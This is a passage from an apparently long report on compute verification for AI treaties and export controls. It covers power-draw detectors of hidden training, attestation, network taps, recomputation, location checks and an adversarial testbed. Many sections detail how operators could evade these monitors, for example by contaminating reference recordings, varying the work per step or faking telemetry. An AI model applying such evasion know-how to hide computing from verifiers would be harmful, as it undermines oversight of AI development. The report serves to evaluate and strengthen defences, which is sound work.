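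An operator can also contaminate the reference deliberately, by training while the verifier records it. Kimpson simulated this by adding windows of training to the reference. In the recording used to set the alarm threshold, which lasted about 28 minutes, 18 windows (a minute and a half) of training cut detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero. When training made up 7% of the part used to teach the detector, the detector missed a full training run but still flagged low-rank adaptation every time. Again, permitted work set off no extra alarms.

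A verifier can look for silent failures with a positive control, which means running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off. This test would have exposed the monitor blinded by idle time, which flagged only 0.17% of training windows, compared with 100% for the working one. But in the minute-and-a-half case, the monitor still flagged over 99% of open training while missing the hidden run. The control is therefore informative only if it closely resembles the hidden work. The verifier must again imagine how an operator might hide training, which is much of the problem the signature check was supposed to avoid.

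Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings while the operator is unable to train. This is sensible, but the verifier then needs another way to establish that a chip isn't training, if only for half an hour. The recordings should also come from several days. In an exploratory test, references made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

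### Following a rhythm at the facility's meter

Fitting a coil to every GPU may be too burdensome for operators. Kimpson and colleagues instead studied a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre, using only simulated power readings. Their detector looks for the power cycle of large-scale training, in which many GPUs compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, roughly once a second.

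The rhythm varies because every step waits for the slowest GPU. A hot chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal, so Kimpson and colleagues used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

The tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it works out how much the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It gives each frequency a contrast, which is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median for that frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

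score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

A path can follow a rhythm that speeds up or slows down, but it incurs a penalty of one unit for each step of 0.0625 cycles a second. Real training leaves a bright line, and a path that follows it gains more in contrast than it loses in penalties. In inference, the bright spots are scattered, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel the gain. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of the 23^36 possible paths without trying them all.

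Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute observations without a dominant training run caused a false alarm. The tracker then detected every undisguised run with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at a level of drift where the tracker detected them all. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

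They also tested eight classes of evasion strategy at a total of 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of those settings. The exceptions involved irregular timing and, more seriously, varying the amount of work per training step, which in its strongest form hid training in 73% of five-minute observations.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they also calculated whether evidence would accumulate over a day. For each observation, they found *p*, the proportion of training-free observations that would score at least as high, and converted it into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). An unremarkable observation with *p* near 1 roughly halves the evidence, while one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by five. The alarm goes off when the product of all the factors exceeds 1,000, so five observations in a row with *p* = 0.01 would be enough. If the observations are independent,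 the average factor at an honest site is no greater than one, so the chance of reaching 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. There were three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days.

This test caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. More time may not be enough to catch the other 13%. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not be expected to catch them even in a month. Whether a run was in this group depended largely on its rhythm. The telemetry results did not settle whether some disguised runs could escape detection permanently, but in this simulation some do.

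The main reason for caution is the simulation. The training part uses a published model of power demand. Its creators compared it with public power readings and engineers' experience, but could not test it against measurements from large facilities because those are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real readings. If customers' requests produce more regular patterns than the team assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 1%.

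A test on a single GPU can't settle the matter, because a single GPU doesn't have to wait for others. On one A100, the rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. NLR's public *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* contains measurements of training and inference on different numbers of nodes of the laboratory's Kestrel supercomputer. They were taken five or ten times a second, which is fast enough for the tracker, but the dataset's whole-facility profiles come from a model too. The test rig that Rahman proposed on Manifund would have six RTX 3090 cards and a current coil, among other sensors. It could help show whether results from one GPU hold for several, but not whether they hold for a data centre, which is a much larger step. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines sensing from even further away, on the grid.

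### A rhythm is not proof of training

The tracker detects a repeating pattern of power use, whatever produces it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a non-AI program that runs in a loop, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They also tested three more elaborate classifiers on the same task, and all three labelled at least 97% of each load as training.

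Better analysis can't remove this limitation altogether. One of the five loads performs every step of training and then discards the result. It draws power in the same pattern as real training, so no method can tell the two recordings apart. Kimpson found the same with the probe on a real GPU, where the signature check flagged every window of a run that discarded its updates. An operator trying to hide training has no reason to discard the updates, but the result shows why a power reading can't prove that a model has learned anything.

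Innocent causes of training-like signals matter more in practice. A group of servers that only read prompts, or that process a large batch of documents overnight, may well have a training-like cycle. The A100's power management also caused a slow oscillation within the frequency range that the tracker searches, though Kimpson and colleagues expect it to be relatively weaker in a large cluster. They suggest keeping a list of known patterns for each facility. This would reduce false alarms, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training match one of those patterns.

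Some training also falls outside the method's scope. The tracker assumes that the GPUs work in step, that their rhythm lies within the range searched, and that nothing smooths the power before it reaches the meter. Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth it, and data centres may legitimately install such storage to protect the grid. The verifier could add a second meter between the chips and the storage, but only if it knows the storage is there, which again depends on honest installation.

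### The price of hiding

Even an imperfect detector can be useful if evading it takes a lot of resources. The power studies quantify this, but they measure different things.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguising a training run reduced its speed by 28–69%, so it would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as long as an open one. However, the hardened detector almost always caught three of their four strategies, so an operator who used those would lose speed without gaining secrecy. The 34–69% loss for diluted low-rank adaptation matters more, because that strategy sometimes evaded the detector. Even that range understates what the operator gives up, because low-rank adaptation can adjust only a small number of weights, and because undisguised low-rank adaptation is faster than the full training used for comparison.

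Varying the work per step to disguise training from the facility meter doesn't slow the chips, but the model learns less from the same data. Lost speed would therefore be a misleading measure of how much the disguise hinders training. Kimpson and colleagues instead trained a small language model to the same accuracy with and without the disguise. One form of it required 267% more computing and the other 93% more.

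The form at the slower end of this range hid 55% of observations, and the day-long test caught every run that used it within six hours. The faster form hid 73% and sometimes escaped detection for a whole day. An informed operator would therefore choose the faster form, which added 93% to training time, or about 81% when Kimpson and colleagues also adjusted the training settings. Strategies based on irregular idle time hid at most 24% of observations, at a setting that added 159% to training time.

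If hiding a run adds 81–93% to the computing it needs, a hidden run would achieve about as much as an open run with a little over half the computing. A state could make up for that by using twice as many chips, or by training for twice as long, which would give the verifier more time to find the run. The measurement comes from a model with 30 million weights, trained on one A100. For the form that needs more computing, a standard formula for the efficiency of training in batches predicted an overhead of 163%, but the experiment found 267%, so it isn't safe to extrapolate either number to a model thousands of times larger.

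Kimpson reports no such costs for the strategies used against the signature check. One strategy is to train on the capacity that inference leaves spare, which might be quite cheap for an operator whose chips are often underused.

### How much computing can a power meter rule out?

Many proposed rules depend on how much training takes place rather than on whether any does. Although every calculation uses energy, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy alone, even when measured by a trusted meter, does very little to establish the amount of training.

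The difficulty is that the energy per calculation isn't fixed. It varies with the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed and voltage, none of which an outside meter can measure. The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could plausibly have used, and this leaves room for something extra:

hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest possible energy per hidden operation

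The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on A100 GPUs and expressed the result as a share of what the machine could do if it ran the declared type of calculation continuously. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed one because some number formats allow more operations per second than others. It is an upper limit that assumes every condition favors the operator at once, but one schedule they designed to hide work still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity.

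With more information, such as the results of re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell as low as 0.059. That is much better, but in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs it would still correspond to the work of nearly 600. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. Power readings are therefore more informative about what kind of work a chip does than about how much, and are probably best used alongside a method that checks the declared work itself.

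### The three detection studies compared

In all three detection studies, the people who built the detector also devised the attacks. The teams are also closely connected. Baker and Kulp co-wrote the paper on six verification layers, and both studies of real GPUs used equipment from the same supplier.

| Study | Hardware | Data | Who designed the attacks | What the detector had not encountered before the test |
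|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 NVL | Real: 1,610 recordings of five seconds | The detector's two builders | Language models, for the 97% accuracy; one strategy at a time, for the attacks. The rescue rule was a response to the strategy it catches |
| Kimpson | One H200 NVL | Real: 23.4 hours of current | The detector's builder | All training and evasion. The 188 episodes and the false alarms come from a separate test day; the 99.9% comes largely from development data |
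| Kimpson and colleagues, facility meter | None for detection; one A100 for the cost of evasion | Simulated | The detector's three builders | The tracker learns from no examples of training, but the thresholds and the test data come from the same simulator |

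## How far have attestation, network taps, recomputation and location checks been tested?

Recomputation, using records from network taps, could confirm that a chip did the work its operator declared, which a power meter can't do. Attestation is for verifying the chip's identity, and location checks are for verifying where it is.

Most of the evidence about these four methods concerns single components. A component test might show that a tap copies everything on a cable, or that a chip's signature is valid. But the system can fail even if every component passes its test, for example because the site has a second cable with no tap. Testing an installed system would mean giving an operator control of a working site and seeing whether they could do prohibited work there undetected.

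### Attestation

An attesting chip signs messages with a private key, a secret number usually put on the chip during manufacture. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

1. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different string.
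2. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the number together with the hash and sends both back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against a list of approved firmware.

The random number stops an operator from reusing an old reply. A valid reply shows that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded just now. It doesn't show what work the chip is doing unless the approved software also reports that.

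Attestation assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. Outside security researchers with physical access to the machines have broken attestation on Intel and AMD server processors, and both companies responded that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. A customer can accept that limit if they trust the people guarding the data centre, but a verifier can't, because the operator it distrusts has physical access.

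This weakness has led some researchers to look for alternatives to keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by its hardware characteristics. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. This goes further than the timed puzzles of Monfared and colleagues, which couldn't tell identical GPUs apart. But re-identification accuracy measures how well the method recognizes chips it has already fingerprinted. An export-control agency would also need to know how hard it is to imitate one of those chips.

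Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments or the suppliers' own governments. Cankaya's proposed system therefore treats every chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the party relying on the chip made and assembled it domestically. The system relies mainly on guards and redundant equipment, and uses signing keys and tamper-evident seals only as extra layers. Attestation is easier to use between a cloud provider and its tenants, because both can usually agree to trust Nvidia and the tenants can't open the servers.

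### Network taps

A network tap on optical fibre can be a simple splitter that diverts part of the light and lets the rest continue. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes a tap that also records the time, hashes the contents and signs the result. The verifier receives only the packet headers (the addressing information attached to the data) and the hashes, while the operator keeps the contents. If the operator later substituted different contents, their hash would not match the one recorded. The contents also stay private, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to a model's weights.

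Cankaya would put another splitter on the tap's output for operators who fear that the tap will leak secrets. The operator could then see every bit that leaves the tap and recompute the hashes to check that it sends nothing else.

The choice of where to put network taps depends largely on cost. The few fibres that connect a data centre to the outside world carry prompts, answers and administrators' commands. Cankaya estimates that tapping them would add less than 0.01% to the site's upfront cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic between machines inside would add about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably require random sampling rather than full capture.

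In theory, the cheap taps at the edge would be enough, because every instruction, input and output has to cross the boundary. This holds only if the site has no other connection and nobody can hide messages in packet timing or headers. Taps inside the building are a backup in case one of these conditions fails.

Inner taps placed between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, capture traffic between racks but miss traffic that stays within one. Most connections inside a rack are copper, which a passive splitter can't tap. Copying their traffic would require modified switches or signal boosters and the cooperation of the companies that make them. Cankaya estimates that it would take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

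This blind spot is large relative to the limits in some proposed rules. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs has a peak speed of roughly 1.8 × 10^17 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, it would perform 10^22 operations in less than two days. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would start to require monitoring at that level. The same rack would take more than five months to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24. To check the lower limit, a verifier would therefore need good taps at the edge or some other evidence about what happens inside each rack.

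Much of the hardware for network taps is already in use. Manufacturers sell optical splitters in volume, and automated trading networks, including one at the German stock exchange, use taps built on programmable chips. According to Cankaya, such taps can read and time-stamp traffic at 800 gigabits per second. This is good evidence that the equipment is fast enough, but weak evidence about security, because a stock exchange controls its own building and wants its taps to work. In April 2026, Cankaya still listed demonstrations and pilots, starting with a site that runs only inference, as future work, as well as a more rigorous account of what an operator could hide from taps in each position.

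### Recomputation

The tap's hashes show that data crossed a cable at a certain time. To check whether the data came from the declared work, someone has to repeat that work, and Cankaya's design includes a way to do this.

1. The operator stores the contents of the recorded traffic.
2. After the verifier has received the hashes, it picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads the contents of those records into a secure group of computers with no connection to the outside, which confirm that the contents match the hashes.
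4. The computers re-run the work and compare the results with the record.
5. Only a verdict in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand leaves the room.

The operator has to commit to every record before it learns which ones the verifier will check. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, Cankaya would consider replacing the secure room with them. These proofs can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs.

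Checking a sample is much cheaper than repeating everything, and a small sample can be surprisingly informative. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose 1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a true record, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of checking at least one false record. This chance is almost the same for ten million records as for a hundred thousand.

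Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. If only one record in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding one, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. If the cheating continues at the same rate, the verifier can spread those checks over ten days, at 300 a day.

The calculation assumes that the record is complete. If an operator leaves a secret job out of the record, the verifier could check every entry and find nothing wrong. Recomputation shows whether the declared work is genuine, but the verifier needs other evidence that nothing else was run. That evidence might come from taps that no traffic can bypass, or from accounting for each chip's time, memory and power. The accounting is still imprecise, as Kimpson and colleagues found when they tried to limit hidden work with a power meter.

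It also assumes that the comparison is always correct. GPUs can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. The comparison must therefore allow for small differences, which may let some false records through. If half got through, the 95% in the example would fall to 78%.

False alarms are just as much of a problem. If one honest record in 1,000 fails the comparison because of a glitch, 300 checks will produce at least one mismatch 26% of the time, which is as often as they would expose an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. The verifier can't interpret a mismatch without knowing how often honest operators cause them, and only tests on real equipment can establish that rate. Cankaya therefore wants tests to identify the typical false alarms and their causes, and a procedure, agreed in advance, for moving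 from a mismatch to fuller disclosure.

The amount of evidence a verifier needs depends on the claim it is checking. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the fraction of computing used for training, are too coarse for many of the rules that states might want. In Cankaya's view, the hardest violation to catch is an operator using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, so the record has to identify each forward pass. Even the full text of a model's answers may not identify the pass, because a slightly different model can produce the same text. Cankaya suggests adding hashes of the intermediate results, which are much less likely to match between models. This would make records harder to fake, but the site would have to produce and store more evidence.

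Taps and recomputation may each work separately but fail when combined. Data centres rarely keep packet headers for long. If a tap hashed the headers along with the contents and the operator then discarded the headers, nobody could reproduce the hash later, so an honest operator would fail the check even though the tap and the hashing both worked. Cankaya found this problem on paper and suggests either hashing only the contents or storing the headers too, which would roughly triple the verifier's storage. Other such problems may appear only when someone connects the parts.

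Cankaya calls the full design a working draft and expects red-teaming "on the drawing board" to improve it before it is ready for the lab. The sampling mathematics is sound and the tap hardware exists, but neither establishes a detection rate for a site that combines them.

### Location checks

The usual proposal for locating AI chips is to time a reply. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of this method on H100 chips. GPS is less suitable because it doesn't work well inside data centres, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. It is also easier to fake than signal delay, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper that argued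 for delay-based checks.

Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can't be farther away than

distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply reaches a landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its request, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, and get a limit of 1,500 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer than either limit because signing takes time and cables don't run straight. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further.

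An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A quick reply therefore proves that whatever answered is close to the landmark, while a slow one proves very little, because a chip in the right place could be on a congested network. This makes the method better at confirming that chips are where they should be than at proving that they were smuggled.

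Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that location checks can be accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site, Tech Times. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives a less precise figure of about 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*, even though it campaigns for the bill. Either would be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Achieving 20 miles would also require very little network delay. A signal travels 32 kilometres through fibre and back in about a third of a millisecond, and each extra half-millisecond adds 50 kilometres to the maximum distance the check can infer. A verifier would therefore need landmarks close to the chips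 and fast, predictable connections to them.

CSET assessed five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and geolocation by timed replies met all four criteria, and that the other methods all fell short on security. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, in which physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

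The cost result is strong, but it comes from a simulation, which can't be used to measure how often real smugglers would defeat the check. Feldgoise also said that timed replies have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added expense would deter. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Precise timing doesn't help if the wrong device answers. The landmark identifies the chip by its signature, so the location check has the same weakness as attestation. Tee and Happel proposed hardware fingerprints for this reason. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the check will correctly report that the chip is in Malaysia.

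### Nvidia's fleet-tracking tool

Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces American export controls. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. In a press release of 30 November 2026, the company said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States.

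The press release doesn't explain how the tool locates a chip. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool combines telemetry from the servers with communication delays. Voltgrid News, again citing Tech Times, reports that the attestation behind it works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would leave out the older H100 and H200, which are still powerful enough to be worth smuggling. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what will happen to companies that refuse.

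The tool is run by the same companies it is meant to check. An honest cloud company has good reason to run it properly, because it wants to pass its audits. A company that has diverted its chips could fail to install the tool or try to make it report a false location, which Voltgrid News says well-resourced adversaries could do. Missing reports would be useful evidence only if someone had a list of every chip sold and who is supposed to have it. This is why *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested combining timed replies with a central registry.

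Neither Nvidia's announcement nor Voltgrid News' report on it mentions an adversarial test by outsiders. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

The 100,000 GPUs show that the software runs on a large scale, but not how well it works when a customer is dishonest. Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there, so it could fairly cheaply compare what the visitors find with what Fleet Intelligence reported. If Nvidia chose the sites at random and published the results, outsiders would have a first estimate of how often the tool is wrong in the field. Finding out how often someone could make it wrong on purpose would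 still require an adversarial test.

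## Has an outside team attacked a complete monitoring system?

As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published an attack on a complete compute-monitoring system, with its sensors, data path, detector and rules for responding to alarms all installed on working chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues warned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies that verification would need. Several teams have since tried to fool their own detectors. Kimpson independently checked Gargiulo and Kulp's power detector, but that check covered only one part of a monitoring system. Companies and intelligence agencies may have attacked whole systems in private, but regulators can't use results they can't see.

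The most concrete public plan for such an attack comes from Lucid Computing, a startup that develops location checks and power monitoring for AI chips.

### The Lucid testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will install a monitoring system in one of the institute's working clusters, and a red team under the institute's authority will try to defeat it. The first version covers two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, which will run live workloads during the tests. It checks three claims, which correspond roughly to Lucid's acceptance targets as follows:

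| Claim | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A hardware identity for each server, checked against its physical location | Detect an unauthorised move |
| What the chips are doing | A signed list of declared jobs, compared with power and network readings | At most 10% error when estimating computing from power on H100 benchmarks; detect network traffic above the approved level |
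| Which model is loaded | Attestation from protected areas of the processors | No target of its own |

Lucid has also set itself the target of fixing every security flaw rated "high" or "critical" that turns up during the tests.

A separate control board starts up before the server does, checks the firmware of the server's components and signs the power readings. The processors attest to the software and the model they are running. A programmable network card and a traffic limiter restrict what enters and leaves, and record measurements of the traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer inside the cluster compares all of this with the declared jobs and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt contains a hash of earlier ones, so nobody can remove one later without detection.

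This would test several assumptions that earlier studies had to make, such as that the readings had not been falsified. The red team is supposed to try falsified power telemetry, substituted firmware, false attestations, hidden network routes and physical tampering.

The terms of the test are good. The institute writes the test plan without advance review by Lucid, and the two agree before testing starts on how to publish the results, including negative ones. Lucid therefore can't prepare its system for particular attacks or withhold an unfavorable result. Lucid did choose the claims and the targets, although it invites others to challenge the claims. The institute also has the physical access that a dishonest operator would have, which makes the test more realistic. But its red team may hesitate to try anything that could damage the institute's own servers or interrupt the work running on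 them.

Lucid has not named the institute or said who is paying. The institute doesn't seem to have built any of the system, but outsiders can't judge whether the institute would benefit if the system passed without knowing who is paying.

It is also unclear whether testing has begun. Lucid writes of kickstarting the project and asks AI companies and governments which claims it should work on. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which dates from late July 2026 or later, describes the testbed as already operating. Neither company has reported results. If the 18 months began around late July 2026, they will end in early 2028.

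### How much the targets would prove

The 10% target applies to benchmarks, which aren't disguised. Disguised workloads more than doubled the median error of the estimator in *FLOP around and find out*. Lucid's estimator could meet its target and still fail in the same way, so the error that the red team can cause matters more. A 10% error also matters more on a larger cluster, since it equals the work of fewer than two GPUs out of 16 but 10,000 out of 100,000.

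The targets for location and network traffic don't include a detection rate. If the red team moved a GPU ten times and the system detected every move, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence, because a system that detects 74% of moves would detect ten in a row about one time in twenty. There is no target for false alarms either, although a cluster running live workloads would be a good place to measure them.

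Whether the target for fixing security flaws is met depends on how hard the red team looks, since it is met automatically if the team finds none. Fixing a flaw also changes the system, and Lucid doesn't say whether the red team will attack the repaired version.

The third claim, about which model is loaded, may be the first to find users. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on verification in May 2026, where this problem received considerable attention, according to FAR.AI's report, *AViD Workshop 2026*. Current methods seem able to handle it, and AI developers have their own reasons to want a solution, such as protecting their models from tampering by insiders. But the report also says that the protected areas in today's processors are usually impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Lucid's first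 version couldn't hold such a model, because its sixteen H100s have 80 gigabytes each, or about 1.3 terabytes in total.

Attestation is also weak against an operator with physical access. Lucid tries to address this by using several kinds of evidence, so that breaking one doesn't defeat the whole system. Much of that evidence still comes from equipment inside the operator's servers. The most interesting thing the red team could learn is probably whether the different kinds of evidence fail separately or together.

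### The parts that are furthest behind

Amodo Design, the engineering firm that supplied the GPU for the power-probe studies, also publishes the *Verification SITREP*, a status report on the field. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on recomputation algorithms but much less on turning them into a working system. It rates four areas "not on track": the security of the servers that re-run the work, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation has not started. Amodo builds some of this technology itself, so its low ratings are more credible than high ones would be.

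The grades matter because checking a random sample of records works only if the taps have recorded everything and nobody has tampered with the servers that do the checking.

Lucid's first version won't fill this gap because it doesn't keep the contents of the traffic, so there is nothing to re-run. Lucid plans to develop recomputation prototypes that red teams can attack in its partners' clusters. Amodo Design is building its own pilot on a rack of H200s, with network taps and software for checking re-run inference.

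Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* shows the sort of problem an outside team might look for. A memory wipe is supposed to prove that a machine isn't hiding anything in its memory, which would help to show that the operator has declared all its work. The machine fills its memory with numbers computed from a starting value that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a time limit for each answer. If the limit is too short for the machine to recompute a number, it must have kept that number in memory, which leaves no room for anything else. The wipe is secure if

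*q* < *γ*

where *q* is how many hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit and *γ* is the smallest number of hashes needed to recompute a missing value. Amodo's processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so with a limit of one millisecond *q* was 40,900. Amodo set *γ* at 65,536. Based on its H200 tests, it estimated that wiping the working memory of one GB200 compute tray would take 43 minutes. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours.

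These figures correct Amodo's first version, which got the wipe times wrong because it left out part of the security requirement. Running the equipment wouldn't necessarily reveal such a mistake, because an insecure wipe runs to completion just as a secure one does. An outside team would also want to examine the safety margin. A cheater who could compute hashes about 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor would break the condition, and Amodo measured the speed of its own hardware, not the fastest a state could obtain.

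### Equipment and people for outside tests

Outsiders can already attack some detectors without anyone's permission. Rahman's project page on Manifund links to the code repository for the telemetry classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings. But code and recordings only allow tests of the detector. A red team needs an installed system to find out whether someone could move a sensor, forge a signature or run a cable around a tap.

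Few such places exist. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a test area in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The area has one cabinet, with room for power, network and physical monitoring equipment, but Lucid doesn't guarantee any GPUs. Amodo doesn't appear to advertise access to its GPUs for people who want to attack a system.

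The field is also tiny and short of talent and money, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which appeals for "independent hackers who love to build and break things", among many others. Cankaya reports on a two-day meeting in Berkeley in early 2026, where the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, brought together about 40 people to plan the technology that a treaty would need. They mostly agreed on a minimal first system, in which operators would declare their workloads and verifiers would check them with devices added to existing data centres and a separate, tightly sealed cluster. The engineers were increasingly interested in small demonstrations, because off-the-shelf parts can come close to what a treaty would require.

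The field is so small that most of the people who understand the systems well enough to attack them are also building them. Cankaya's list of participants includes Kulp, who worked on one of the power detectors, and Happel, who worked on GPU fingerprinting. Cankaya also found that China had essentially no research community working on treaty verification, so the Chinese government would have few experts of its own who could attack a proposed system.

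The workshop in May was larger, with over 100 researchers and engineers, and took place alongside a major computer security conference. Its programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), set out questions about how researchers should evaluate verification systems against evasion, false readings and hidden computing, what benchmarks, datasets and red-teaming frameworks they would need, and how to make systems fail in ways that people can detect. Kimpson's monitor failed in a way that people could not detect when its reference recording was wrong. The organisers offered research grants after the workshop, but the programme's questions suggest that the field had not yet settled how to run an adversarial test, let alone one on a whole system.

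### What the Lucid project could establish

If the red team defeats Lucid's sixteen-GPU system, the result could also matter for much larger ones. A flaw in the control board's firmware, for instance, would be present in every copy of the board. The project could also expose problems that appear only when the parts are connected, like the discarded packet headers that Cankaya found on paper. If Lucid decides to measure false alarms, the project could produce the first false-alarm rate for a complete system on real customers' or researchers' work.

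Lucid plans to publish its design and the red team's methods so that others can repeat the tests. Publishing them would also make it easier for a state to build a replica and practise attacks in secret. Cankaya argues that open red-teaming still helps the defence, because an attacker would have to find a weakness the red team missed and get past every layer of protection on each attempt. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how skilled the red team was and how much time it had.

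If the system survives, the result will be harder to extend to larger clusters. Lucid says nobody has solved scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips, and expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and making sure each is properly installed. At 40% of their peak speed, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues starts to require monitoring. They would need about five years to reach 10^24, where the treaty's ban begins. The red team could therefore try to hide a real training run large enough to require monitoring, but not one large enough to be banned.

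Lucid also acknowledges that its system can't detect chips outside the monitored servers, that it will measure and limit side-channel leaks rather than eliminate them, and that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Yet it considers an architecture that survives the red team ready to become a reference design and be scaled up. Developing the design further would then make sense, but installing it widely would be premature, because the red team would not have attacked the large installations where Lucid expects the worst problems.

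## Why do results from one node and one vendor not justify reliance?

If a detector caught nearly all disguised training in a study, we can expect it to do the same at a real site only if the site resembles the study in everything that affects the detector's errors. People who argue for relying on compute-monitoring systems often leave this assumption unstated. A real site might differ in its size, chips and workloads, in how long the verifier has to watch, in whether the sensors can be trusted, and in how capable the opponent is.

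Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every one. The ten include testing only in the laboratory, ignoring how rare attacks are and assuming the wrong kind of attacker, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The GPU detectors' developers disclose most of the gaps in their own work, so the remaining task is to work out how much each gap matters.

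### From eight GPUs to ten thousand

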